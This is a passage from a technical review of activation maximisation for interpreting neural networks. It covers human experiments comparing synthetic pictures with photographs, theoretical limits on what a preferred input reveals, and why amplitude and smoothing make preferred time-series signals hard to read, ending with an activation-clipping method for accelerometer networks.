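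With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs on all seven convolutional networks, and scores with them tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. The researchers found no sound way to make synthetic pictures for the other two networks, which were vision transformers.

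Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the search for each unit, because most earlier work had tuned it on GoogLeNet and poor settings could have explained the low scores. They also required every picture to activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. The pictures therefore met the goal of activation maximisation, but they still helped people less than photographs did.

Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples did make its synthetic pictures more useful than those from an ordinary one. This fits the view that noisy pictures and adversarial examples have a common cause. Photographs were still far more helpful for both networks.

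The researchers then made the task harder on two of the networks by using less extreme test photographs. The strong photograph in each pair still activated the unit more than 99% of the dataset did, and the weak one came from the matching point at the low end. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic pictures.

A preferred image may help people recognise the few inputs that activate a unit most, but give them little information about inputs that activate it slightly less. The comparison would be unfair if the new test photographs belonged to a separate group that activates the unit for a different reason. That is less likely, because the activations formed a single distribution that tapered off smoothly, with no sign of separate groups.

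In most of these experiments the unit was the average of a whole feature map, so results for a single position could be different.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the activation range, from which participants could learn almost nothing about the unit. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but participants reached 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Participants could still use the weakly activating photographs to rule out an answer. If those all show sky, for example, a test photograph full of sky is probably the wrong answer.

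This affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but the transformer's score was about 27 percentage points above its new baseline, compared with about 23 for the ResNet-50. The control used only photographs, so it doesn't show how much elimination raised the scores for synthetic pictures.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature responded in each photograph. One task was to click where the feature would respond in a new photograph, and the other was to describe the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single filters.

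In the clicking task, where chance is 50, ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, scored 86. Four newer networks of similar size, trained for general use, scored between 71 and 80. DINOv2 scored lowest of these even though people were most confident when describing its features, so feeling that you understand a feature is poor evidence that you do.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's classification accuracy and its scores on these tasks, but with only six networks they could have missed a fairly strong one. They found that networks whose features respond to small, confined areas scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91. The 2023 study found no reliable link of this kind, but it compared individual units rather than network averages, so both results can be true.

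Every participant saw the synthetic picture together with the photographs and heatmaps. The experiment therefore can't show whether the picture added anything.

### Do newer pictures help people more?

The experiments up to 2023 used pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or close variants, so newer methods might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of one newer method, MACO, with 174 participants, based on the task with the covered squares. The test compared two versions of MACO with the older method and with no pictures. People who saw pictures from either version of MACO were significantly more likely to choose correctly than those who saw the older pictures.

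Görgün and colleagues used a similar task in their 42-person test of VITAL, which included nine randomly chosen intermediate units of a ResNet50. The older Fourier method scored 87%, MACO 89% and VITAL 95%. Participants were also somewhat more confident with VITAL, at 2.4 out of 3, compared with 2.1 for the other two methods.

These scores are much higher than the 67% from 2021, even for the older method. But the experiments used different networks and units, and the nine units in the VITAL test may have been easy. No scores were reported in that test for people who saw photographs or no pictures, so it is evidence that VITAL's pictures are better than MACO's, but not that they are better than photographs.

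A separate study by Görgün and colleagues had 58 participants and three parts. In one, people rated how well pictures of intermediate units matched the photographs that activate those units most. VITAL scored far better than MACO, but this comparison favours VITAL because it builds its pictures to resemble such photographs inside the network. In another part, which gives stronger evidence, people described pictures of classes in their own words without being told the class, and a language model measured how close each description was to the correct name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, but this part didn't include intermediate units.

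### How the network processes synthetic and natural images

Human experiments measure what people learn from a picture. Researchers can also check whether the network processes the picture in the same way as a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues did this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), using class pictures from Inception V1. They chose the output layer because the correct subject of each picture is known. A picture for "cat" should activate the earlier units that respond to paws, ears and fur, as photographs of cats do.

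At each layer they listed the activations that an image produced and compared the lists for pairs of images. Their measure was the rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units most and the same units least. They compared three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a photograph and a synthetic picture of the same class

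They rescaled the results so that the average for two photographs of the same class was 1 and the average for different classes was 0. Suppose that in some layer these averages were 0.5 and 0.3 before rescaling, and photographs had a correlation of 0.35 with synthetic pictures of their class. The rescaled similarity would be (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

Through the first two thirds of the network, the real result was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

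The mismatch continued beyond the earliest layers into layers that, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects. Differences in the earliest layers alone would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different edges and colours from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. A synthetic picture can be off-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and produce the same output as a natural image through different processing.

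The experiment covered only the class outputs of one network, using one method. It would be harder to run on intermediate filters, because nobody knows in advance which photographs belong with each filter. A picture can also pass the test without being a good explanation. VITAL, for instance, should do better than the older method almost by design.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its preferred images misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on preferred images.

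### What a maximum can guarantee

The same paper examines mathematically when a preferred image is guaranteed to give any information about other inputs. It assumes a perfect search, so the analyst knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, as well as the activations themselves. The analyst must then predict the activation *f*(*x*) for a new input *x*.

One strategy always works to some extent. If the activation ranges from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5. In general, guessing the midpoint limits the error to

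(f_max − f_min)/2.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, another possible unit has the same highest and lowest points but behaves so differently elsewhere that the other strategy's error is at least as large.

A preferred input doesn't show how a unit responds to other inputs. Suppose a unit has a single input between 0 and 1, and its activation is 0 when the input is 0 and 10 when the input is 1. The activation could stay near 0 until the input almost reaches 1, or it could jump to nearly 10 as soon as the input rises above 0. The preferred input is 1 in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from it whether the activation at 0.5 is closer to 0 or to 10.

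Knowing that the unit belongs to a network trained on data doesn't restore the guarantee, and neither does knowing that its activation never falls when an input value rises. Knowing a limit on how quickly the activation can change helps only if the limit is small, and then only to tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The result even covers a plain weighted sum with two or more inputs. For example, if both inputs are between 0 and 1, the units x₁ + 9x₂ and 9x₁ + x₂ each have a maximum of 10 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But at (1, 0), the first gives 1 and the second gives 9.

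This last case depends on how the analyst limits the input. In the proof, each pixel has its own fixed range, so the preferred input of a weighted sum shows only the sign of each weight. If the analyst limits the total size of the input instead, the preferred input is a scaled copy of the weights, as Erhan and colleagues pointed out. For the two units above, the preferred inputs would then be proportional to (1, 9) and (9, 1), so the analyst could tell the units apart. This works for a first-layer filter before ReLU, but not for deeper units.

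The theorem means that a preferred image can't be treated as a description of a unit's behaviour in general, however good the search. A handful of photographs wouldn't determine the behaviour of an arbitrary unit either. But the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that preferred images are usually uninformative. People in the experiments used them to make better predictions than chance.

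### The case for using the pictures anyway

Defenders of activation maximisation can accept much of this and still use the pictures to form hypotheses. Olah and colleagues themselves wrote in 2017 that the method alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend it for exploring a network, but not for confirming a conclusion.

In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), researchers used a neural network to predict activity in the human visual system, then synthesised images to raise the predicted activity of chosen brain areas. They showed some of these images to people in a brain scanner and measured the responses, which could have shown that the images did not raise activity as predicted. Units in an artificial network are easier to test, because a researcher can run thousands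 of new images through the network with little effort.

A second defence is to show synthetic pictures alongside real examples. For the feather unit, photographs show the natural setting, and a synthetic picture might show which detail matters. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this combination, as Olah and colleagues did before them. In the 2021 experiment, however, five photographs with four synthetic pictures helped people no more than nine photographs did. That experiment used the older pictures and only one task, so the combination may still help with better pictures.

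Synthetic images also have practical advantages over searching photographs. Zhou and colleagues argue that checking every unit against a large collection takes a lot of computation, and that the collection may lack the most informative images. Missing images matter most for units that respond to something rare.

The third defence is that better assumptions about natural images will produce better pictures. The results for MACO and VITAL support this, but researchers disagree about which assumptions to use. Fel and colleagues avoid generators because these can add their own details. Zhou and colleagues object that hand-made regularisers introduce biases too. More natural-looking pictures can't settle the disagreement, because each method itself adds the natural appearance.

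### Controls for a preferred image

Several inexpensive checks follow from this evidence. They can't prove that an interpretation is right, but they can expose common mistakes:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Repeat the search from several random starts | The pictures have nothing in common |
| Repeat it on the same network with random weights | The pictures look like those from the trained network |
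| Change the regulariser and its strength | The supposed feature disappears |
| Compare the result with the starting image | Little has changed |
| Compare its activation with those of real inputs | It lies far outside their range |
| Look at real inputs with high and moderate activations | The supposed feature is missing from them |
| Compare responses in earlier layers | The picture is no closer to relevant inputs than to unrelated ones |

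*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* illustrates three of these checks. One feature in a diffusion model produced pictures of a human figure from different random starts, and real images that activated it also contained people. These results held at two of the three stages of image generation where the feature was most active. At the other stage, the search returned plain images that resembled its starting point, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best stage. The human figure is therefore a reasonable interpretation for those two stages, but the plain images are not evidence of what the feature detects.

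A unit may respond to several unrelated things, so searches from different starting points can produce different pictures without having failed. Real examples can help distinguish this from searches that stopped at poor solutions.

Comparing the trained network to the one with random weights shows whether the pattern depends on training. In the earlier example of a filter that moves two samples at a time, the stride alone produced a sawtooth. A network with the same strides and random weights could produce similar patterns, which an analyst who saw only the trained network might mistake for something it had learned. The search settings must be the same for both networks, because a strong regulariser can also make unrelated units look alike.

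The most demanding check is to write down what the unit is supposed to respond to, then use that description to predict its activation on new inputs. These should include inputs with moderate activations, and edited versions in which the supposed feature is missing or appears without its usual surroundings. If people make the predictions, there should be control groups who see no pictures, uninformative pictures or only real examples. Without the group that sees only real examples, a study can show that a new kind of synthesised picture is better than an old one, but not that synthesised pictures are needed.

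## Why the same procedure gives signals that are hard to read

A search over signals can fail in three ways. The signal can keep growing for as long as the search runs. The search can return a signal of sensible size that is still off-distribution, such as a heart recording without heartbeats. Or it can return a pattern that the unit detects and that occurs in the data, but that nobody looking at the plot can name.

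These failures need different fixes. A limit on amplitude stops a runaway search, but the result can still look nothing like a recording. A realistic result helps little if people can't interpret real recordings either. Several separate causes can make a plot unreadable, so the plot alone doesn't show which failure occurred.

### Signals have no natural ceiling

A pixel has a fixed range, usually 0 to 255, so a search over images can go no further than full brightness. Sensors have limits too, but researchers often rescale signals to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training. *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* (2022), a study of a network that classifies sleep stages from EEG, does this separately for each recording. On that scale, 3 is a large value and 300 is unrealistic, but the network can process either one.

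Larger inputs also tend to give larger activations. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, proved that in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by the same number:

f(αx) = αf(x).

The proof goes layer by layer. Doubling the input doubles every response in the first layer. The signs stay the same, so ReLU sets the same responses to zero. The next layer therefore receives exactly twice its earlier input, and the argument repeats. The proof also holds for an intermediate unit, which is the output of the layers before it. If any signal activates the unit, doubling that signal doubles the activation, so the activation has no maximum.

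Most networks do have biases, which make the scaling only approximate. For example, if the peak filter (−1, 2, −1) has a bias of −5 and the input is (0, *s*, 0), the activation is 0 at *s* = 1, 1 at *s* = 3, 7 at *s* = 6 and 19 at *s* = 12. Above *s* = 2.5, it rises by 2 for every unit of *s*, without limit.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that deep ReLU networks behave in much the same way. As an input grows, each ReLU eventually stays on or stays off. From then on, the network acts as a fixed weighted sum plus a constant, so the activation changes linearly. If it increases in any direction the search can take, the search has no end point. They note that their main theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

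A runaway search also misrepresents what the unit does at normal amplitudes. In the example, the bias keeps the unit from responding to a peak of height 1 or 2, but only lowers the activation for a peak of height 1,000 from 2,000 to 1,995. As the search runs further, the biases matter less, until the result describes the network as if it had no biases.

Maximising a class probability instead of a raw score hides the problem of growing amplitude. In a network without biases, multiplying the signal by 10 turns logits of 2 and 1 into 20 and 10. This raises the probability of the first class from 73% to over 99.99% without changing the signal's shape. The gradient almost vanishes near 100%, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, so the search stalls. An analyst could mistake this for convergence, but the final amplitude depends on where the gradient faded, not on how large real signals are.

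How much the amplitude matters depends on the signal. *Equivariance-based self-supervised learning for audio signal recovery from clipped measurements* (2024) assumes that an audio signal divided by 10 is still a valid signal, which is reasonable because a violin is still recognisable when it is quieter. An accelerometer trace of a walk no longer represents the same walk when multiplied by 10, so the analyst needs to take an amplitude limit from the data.

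### Why the result is so often a plain wave

Activation maximisation may reveal little about a linear filter's shape, even if the analyst fixes the input's energy (the sum of its squared values) so that the input can't grow without limit. If the objective is the mean squared response over the whole feature map, the best input is a sine wave at the frequency that the filter passes most strongly.

To see why, start with what a linear filter does to a sine wave. It returns a sine wave of the same frequency and changes only the amplitude and the timing. Call the factor by which it multiplies the amplitude at frequency *k* the gain, *H*ₖ, and let *E*ₖ be the input's energy at that frequency. Energy depends on the square of the amplitude, so the response has energy *H*ₖ²*E*ₖ at that frequency. The total energy of a signal is the sum of its energies at all frequencies (Parseval's theorem). For an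 input of *N* samples, this gives

mean squared response = (1/N) · Σₖ Hₖ²Eₖ.

Because the energies *E*ₖ must add up to the fixed total *E*, the sum is *E* times a weighted average of the squared gains. That average can't exceed the largest squared gain, so the sum is greatest when all the energy is at the frequency with the largest gain. The wave's phase, or starting point, doesn't appear in the formula, so every phase is equally good.

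Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) proved this for image filters in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. The exact result assumes that the end of the input is joined to its start. Without that assumption, a sine wave is still nearly optimal, and the possible shortfall shrinks as the input grows. If the filter responds most to a constant level, the best input is constant. If several frequencies tie for the largest gain, any mixture of them does equally well.

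Applied to a signal with 100 samples per second, the filter [1, 0, −1] subtracts from each sample the one that comes 20 milliseconds later. Its gain at frequency *f* is 2|sin(2πf/100)|, which is 0 for a constant signal, about 1.2 at 10 Hz, 2 at 25 Hz and 0 again at 50 Hz. A 25 Hz wave takes 40 milliseconds per cycle, so samples 20 milliseconds apart are equal in size and opposite in sign, and subtracting one from the other doubles the value.

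For a single position in the feature map, the best input is still a copy of the filter, with zeros everywhere else. For the whole map, that copy uses its energy less well than a wave does. The table shows this for eight samples, with the end joined to the start:

| Input | Energy | Sum of squared responses | Response per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
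| 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 8 | 32 | 4 |

The two inputs that score 4 are both 25 Hz waves. They look different when plotted because their amplitudes and starting points differ, but those differences are unrelated to the filter.

Many searches average the responses after ReLU instead of squaring them, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. For [1, 0, −1] the best input is still a 25 Hz wave, but its phase now affects the result. The repeating pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) gives an average of 1, while the same wave at a different phase, (1.4, 0, −1.4, 0), has about the same energy but gives 0.7. For other filters the best input may not be a pure sine wave.

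Filters with different shapes can give the same picture. The filter [1, 0, −1] responds to a fall, [1, 0, −1, 0, 1] to a dip between two peaks, and [3, 0, −1] mainly to the height of one sample. All three have their largest gain at 25 Hz, so they share a preferred input under the squared objective. Reversing the order of a filter's weights doesn't change its gains. A filter tuned to a sudden jump and a slow decay therefore gives the same picture as one tuned to a slow build-up and a sudden drop, even though the two patterns could be different events in an engine.

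Image filters lose less information in this way. In the theorem of Saxe and colleagues, the best image is a wave with one frequency across the picture and another down it. The two frequencies determine both the spacing and the angle of the stripes, whereas a one-dimensional wave has a frequency but no orientation. People can tell fine diagonal stripes from fine vertical ones, and can name both.

A clean oscillation isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. The theorem holds for any filter, and Saxe and colleagues illustrated it with six filters of random weights, each of which responded most strongly to a sinusoidal pattern. Even in a trained filter, the preferred frequency may have little to do with the task. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) found that networks trained on images with random labels learned first-layer features consistent with those of normally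 trained networks. The paper suggests that these features come from the images, the training algorithm or both.

The derivation explains why a plain wave is a common result, but it covers only one linear filter. A deeper unit combines many filters with ReLU between them, so other results are possible. Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021), in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, maximised the filters in all six convolutional layers of a network that predicts a person's sex from EEG. The preferred inputs had broad spectra instead of a single spike. In the first layer, the energy fell with frequency, as it does in ordinary EEG. Theta and alpha rhythms (roughly 4 to 12 Hz) contributed more in deeper layers.

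The spectra may be broad partly because a search approaches the best wave slowly. For [1, 0, −1], the squared gain is 4 at 25 Hz and 3.62 at 20 Hz. Under the squared objective, each wave grows in proportion to its squared gain, so a step that enlarges the 25 Hz wave by 4% enlarges the 20 Hz wave by 3.62%. After 400 such steps, the ratio of the 25 Hz wave to the 20 Hz wave has grown only about fourfold, so much of the starting noise would remain. Truong and colleagues stopped after 400 steps because further steps changed little, which suggests that slow convergence isn't the whole explanation. Their regularisers probably shaped the spectra too.

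### Smoothing helps to choose the frequency

Truong and colleagues combined a total variation penalty, a penalty on the sum of absolute values, and random shifts, all common in work on images. Total variation penalises a high-frequency wave more than a low-frequency wave of the same amplitude. The falling spectrum in the first layer could therefore come from the total variation penalty as much as from the filters.

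Smoothing is usually justified on the grounds that natural signals have most of their energy at low frequencies. This is true of both photographs and EEG. A slightly blurred photograph of a dog is still recognisable, but an EEG network can rely on a fast component that carries little energy. Some filters in the fourth and fifth layers of the EEG network differed in how they responded to frequencies above 25 Hz. Truong and colleagues suggest that the network may use these frequencies as features, or to flag recordings with artefacts. Heavy smoothing would hide such filters in either case.

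The effect is easy to calculate for [1, 0, −1]. Keep the energy fixed, and subtract from the mean squared response λ times the mean squared difference between neighbouring samples. Per unit of mean squared input, a wave of frequency *f* then scores

4 sin²(2πf/100) − 4λ sin²(πf/100).

This is largest where cos(2πf/100) = λ/4, as long as λ is no more than 4:

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Frequency of the preferred input |
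|---|---|
| 0 | 25 Hz |
| 2 | 16.7 Hz |
| 3 | 11.5 Hz |
| 3.5 | 8.0 Hz |
| 4 or more | 0 Hz (a flat line) |

The filter is the same in every row. A reader who saw only the 8 Hz wave might describe the filter as an alpha-rhythm detector, although it passes 25 Hz about twice as strongly as 8 Hz. Too much smoothing usually makes a photograph look blurred, but it can turn a signal into a clean wave at the wrong frequency, and the reader can't see the error in the plot.

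Random shifts can also act as smoothing when the unit is a single position. Suppose each step shifts the signal by 0, 1, 2 or 3 samples, all equally likely. The search then follows the average of four shifted copies of the filter, which is (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1)/4. This average doesn't respond to a 25 Hz wave, because the wave repeats every four samples and the responses of the four copies cancel. It responds most strongly at about 12 Hz. In an image, a shift of a few pixels is small compared with an eye or a wheel, but in a signal, a shift of a few samples can be a whole cycle of the pattern that the unit detects.

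Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, applied many of the image regularisers to signals because they found that an unrestricted search overfits to noise. They tried moving averages, Gaussian blur and exponential smoothing, and their final method includes two penalties on differences between neighbours. They also criticise an earlier method, which adjusted the spectrum of an EEG sample instead of its individual values, for giving results "overly focused on periodicity". Both concerns are reasonable, but in a network that monitors an engine, the same smoothing could remove a rapid vibration that indicates a fault.

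The same problem occurs in video. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, studied a network that recognises actions from a colour frame and from optical flow, which records how each part of the scene moves. They penalised changes across space and changes over time separately. One unit seemed to detect people playing the tabla, a pair of hand drums. With strong penalties on both kinds of change, its preferred input showed a patch of skin colour and horizontal movement in the same area, which the researchers interpreted as the drummer's head. Without the penalty on changes over time, it showed a drum with hands near it and a rapid oscillation where the hands would strike.

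Feichtenhofer and colleagues report that the inputs found at different settings all activated the units strongly, and conclude that the units respond to a range of speeds. An analyst who had tried only the strong penalty would have missed the drumming, though the drumming isn't necessarily a more correct result than the head movement.

### Length, timing and linked channels

Thirty seconds of EEG from one electrode at 100 Hz gives 3,000 values, about one-fiftieth as many as a 224 × 224 colour image. Even so, *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* notes that two earlier studies had used activation maximisation to examine patterns over time only on samples of about 30 points, and that this approach did not extend well to the lengths used for EEG.

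The signals may be hard to read partly because many recordings have no natural unit to display. An electrocardiogram (ECG) repeats a similar waveform with every heartbeat, so a single beat can represent much of the recording. Resting EEG doesn't repeat this regularly. A preferred input of 3,000 samples can contain useful events at any position, mixed with stretches that contribute little, and the reader has no template for telling them apart.

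Length also changes the effect of a penalty. If the total energy is fixed, a wave spread over four times as many samples has half the amplitude. Total variation adds up over all the samples, so a value of λ that works on short signals can be too strong on long ones. For this reason, Schlegel and colleagues divide one of their two smoothness penalties by the number of steps. These are problems with settings and are easier to fix than the lack of a natural unit.

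A whole-map objective also discards information about timing. *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks* (2017) collected the stretches of real EEG that activated each filter most and took their median. If the stretches share a rhythm at a similar phase, the median resembles that rhythm, but if their phases differ, peaks and troughs tend to cancel. A preferred input with an arbitrary phase can't show whether the phases were similar.

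Some evidence suggests that real filters encode shape as well as frequency. In *Retrieving Filter Spectra in CNN for Explainable Sleep Stage Classification*, Goerttler, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the first layers of two networks trained on sleep recordings. Up to about 12 Hz, the filters passed the frequencies at which the sleep stages differed. At higher frequencies this match disappeared, but the filters had similar spectra across two datasets. They take this as a sign that the filters capture the general shape of EEG waves at these frequencies. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, a sine wave at a filter's peak frequency would leave out the shape that the filter detects.

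Average spectra can also omit the timing between channels. If a rhythm starts at the front of the scalp and moves to the back, the electrodes in both places have a peak at the same frequency, and their average spectra don't show the movement. Truong and colleagues made animated scalp maps from their preferred inputs to avoid missing such changes.

When channels depend closely on each other, a search that changes them independently can produce an impossible input. Siddiqui and colleagues trained a network to forecast internet traffic from two channels, the traffic itself and its rate of change. The traffic determines the rate of change. For example, traffic of (2, 3, 5) has successive changes of (1, 2). They ran a method closely related to activation maximisation, which starts from noise and looks for an input that gives a chosen output. The search reached the chosen forecast mainly by altering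 the rate-of-change channel, with only minor changes to the traffic, so the two channels no longer had to describe the same record.

Colour channels in photographs also depend on each other, but any mixture of red, green and blue is a possible colour. For the traffic network, the analyst could search over the traffic alone and recompute the rate of change at every step. This works only when a formula links the channels. It would not work for neighbouring electrodes, which pick up some of the same brain activity, because no simple formula gives one electrode's reading from another's.

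### Can people read the plot?

The remaining explanation, from Rojat and colleagues, is that people understand a photograph or a text at once but aren't used to seeing data as a line that changes over time. They conclude that interpreting signals takes expert knowledge or additional methods, and that judging explanations by eye may work less well for signals than for images. They cite Siddiqui and colleagues for the claim that time series are unintuitive, but Siddiqui and colleagues assume this without testing it on readers. Later in the same paper, Siddiqui and colleagues also write that people understand the network's inputs and outputs well and that only the representations in between are obscure.

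The claim is plausible for people without training, but it can't be true of everyone. Cardiologists read ECG traces daily, and people who read EEG labelled many sleep datasets. *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* used a dataset in which experts had assigned a sleep stage to every 30 seconds of 153 recordings, each about 20 hours long. Clinical guidelines describe the waveforms and rhythms these experts look for. The claim is more convincing for engine vibration or wrist acceleration, whose patterns have fewer established names.

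Experts can also make sense of odd signals when these are real recordings. Truong and colleagues searched their recordings for the ones that activated the network's outputs most, and found that some were not physiologically plausible as brain activity. One contained strong drifts, which they identified as probable eye movements. Experience with real traces doesn't prepare anyone to read an off-distribution signal, though, because nobody has seen one before. If experts can name the pattern in the recordings that activate a unit but not in its preferred input, the synthesis is probably at fault. If they can't name the pattern in either, the unit may respond to something people have no word for.

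Even a beginner can read a synthetic signal when the pattern is simple. Siddiqui and colleagues also trained a network to detect anomalies in artificial records of pressure, temperature and torque. The anomalies were isolated spikes, which never occurred in the pressure channel. The search started from noise with a predicted anomaly probability of 8%. It added spikes, raising the probability to 99.9%, and left the pressure almost unchanged, as a correct explanation should. But the researchers had put the spikes into the data and knew what to look for, and they maximised the network's output rather than an intermediate filter.

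Change over time doesn't by itself make the results hard to read either, as the video network shows. One intermediate unit responded most strongly to coloured blobs in the frame and moving circles in the optical flow, which Feichtenhofer and colleagues linked to billiards. They linked other units to flute playing and several ball sports. The output for "applying lipstick" responded to moving eyes, apparently because people in the training videos kept their eyes still while putting on eye make-up but not while putting on lipstick. The researchers made these interpretations themselves, with sample videos for comparison, and didn't test whether other people would agree.

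Video changes over time just as an accelerometer trace does, but each frame is also a picture. A viewer can recognise a ball or a face first and then describe how it moves. A single accelerometer sample is only a number, so the reader has to recognise the pattern entirely from how the values change over time.

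## Limiting amplitude: filters trained on accelerometer data

Human activity recognition means identifying what someone is doing, such as walking or cycling, from sensors on or around their body. Most methods for explaining networks that do this are forms of attribution. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into seven families of methods, none of which is activation maximisation.

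A group at Osaka University applied activation maximisation to intermediate filters and measured how realistic the results were. *Preliminary Investigation of Visualizing Human Activity Recognition Neural Network* (Hara, Yoshimura and Maekawa, 2019) used a low-pass filter, which removes fast oscillations. *Toward Understanding Acceleration-based Activity Recognition Neural Networks with Activation Maximization* (Yoshimura, Maekawa and Hara, 2021) limited the activations instead. The fullest account is a chapter of Yoshimura's dissertation, *Research on Complex Activity Recognition in Industrial Domains* (2023).

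The dissertation is about identifying the work that people do in factories and warehouses. Yoshimura expected line managers to distrust a network they couldn't inspect, and hoped that showing them what its filters detect would increase their trust. Developers could also use the results to spot a network that is too large, because many of its filters would have similar preferred inputs.

### The networks and the plain search

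Yoshimura used two public datasets. In DSADS, eight people perform 19 daily and sporting activities, and in MHEALTH, ten people perform 12. Two three-axis accelerometers, one on an arm and one on a leg, gave six channels. Yoshimura reduced the data to 30 samples per second and cut it into one-second windows, so each channel of a window has 30 numbers.

The network has three convolutional layers, each with 64 filters of width five. The receptive fields in successive layers are 5, 9 and 13 samples, so even a third-layer filter covers less than half a second. On people left out of training, the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed activities and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 for DSADS and 0.96 for MHEALTH.

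The convolutional layers apply the same filters to every channel separately, so a search needs only one channel and can't produce impossible combinations of channels. For the same reason, no filter in these layers can detect how the arm and leg move together.

Each search maximised the mean of a feature map. It started from a 2 Hz sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3 G, where 1 G is the acceleration due to gravity, and ran for 5,000 steps. Without a regulariser, one filter's preferred input reached 10 G, although about 95% of the recorded accelerations were within 1.5 G. The filter's activations on this input were about 15 times the 95th percentile of its activations on the training data.

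The signal grew without reaching a maximum, as the theory of ReLU networks predicts, and the decaying learning rate limited its size. The rate started at 0.01 and shrank by 0.1% at every step, so with a constant gradient, the 5,000 steps would change the signal by about 10 times the gradient. A slower decay would have allowed a larger signal.

### Why limits on the signal failed

Clipping the signal limits its amplitude, as it does for pixel values in images. The sensor's measuring range is too wide to be a useful limit because it extends far beyond normal human movement. Yoshimura tried a limit of ±1.5 G, but some activations were still extreme.

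Clipping limits each sample but not the combination of samples. With the peak filter (−1, 2, −1) from earlier, a gentle peak of (1, 1.5, 1) gives an activation of 1, whereas (−1.5, 1.5, −1.5) gives 6. Both are within the limit, but the second needs a jump of 3 G in a thirtieth of a second and an equal drop straight afterwards. A tighter limit would prevent this, but filters differ in how sensitive they are to amplitude, so a limit that suits one filter may be too tight or too loose for another.

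The 2019 low-pass filter did worse. When Yoshimura tested the method again, the signals for all 64 first-layer filters exceeded 10 G on both datasets, as did those for more than half the filters in the deeper layers. A low-pass filter lets slow waves through at any amplitude, so it doesn't stop them growing. Yoshimura suggests another reason, that filtering at every step changes the waveform too much for a search that works by small adjustments.

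### Limiting the activations instead

Nobody knows in advance what amplitude suits a given filter, but its normal range of activations is easy to measure. Yoshimura ran the training data through the network, collected each filter's non-zero activations, and set a threshold

t = μ + 2σ,

where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. An activation above *t* suggests that the stretch of signal behind it is unlike the training data.

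The first remedy, the extreme activation penalty, is the average amount by which activations exceed the threshold:

R_EAP = mean of (aᵢ − t) over all positions i where aᵢ > t.

Suppose a feature map is (1, 0, 2, 5, 7, 3) and *t* is 4. The 5 and the 7 exceed the threshold by 1 and 3, so the penalty is the mean of these, 2. Yoshimura gave the penalties a weight of 0.1, so the objective is the mean activation, 3, minus 0.2, or 2.8. If the 7 grows to 9, the mean activation rises to 3.33 and the weighted penalty to 0.3, which gives 3.03. The objective rises despite the larger penalty, so the activation could still grow during the search.

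The second remedy, activation clipping, replaces each activation by

min(aᵢ, t)

before taking the mean. The feature map becomes (1, 0, 2, 4, 4, 3), with a mean of 2.33. If the 7 grows to 9, the mean is still 2.33, so the search gains nothing. With both remedies the objective falls from 2.13 to 2.03, and the search now has a reason to reduce the activation.

The full method also penalises the signal's norm (the square root of the summed squares) and total variation, again with a weight of 0.1. Doubling the signal doubles both penalties and, ignoring biases, the mean activation. If the mean activation exceeds the weighted penalties for a small signal, it also exceeds them for a larger signal of the same shape, so these penalties can't stop the signal growing. The extreme activation penalty can't either, because it also grows in proportion to the signal once activations are far above the threshold.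 Clipping limits the gain from activation while the penalties keep growing, so the objective peaks at a finite signal size.

To Yoshimura's knowledge, this is the first work to regularise activation maximisation with activation values. In earlier work on video, Feichtenhofer and colleagues divided each unit's activation by its highest value on validation data. This puts units on a common scale, so the same penalty weights suit more of them, but it does not cap the activation.

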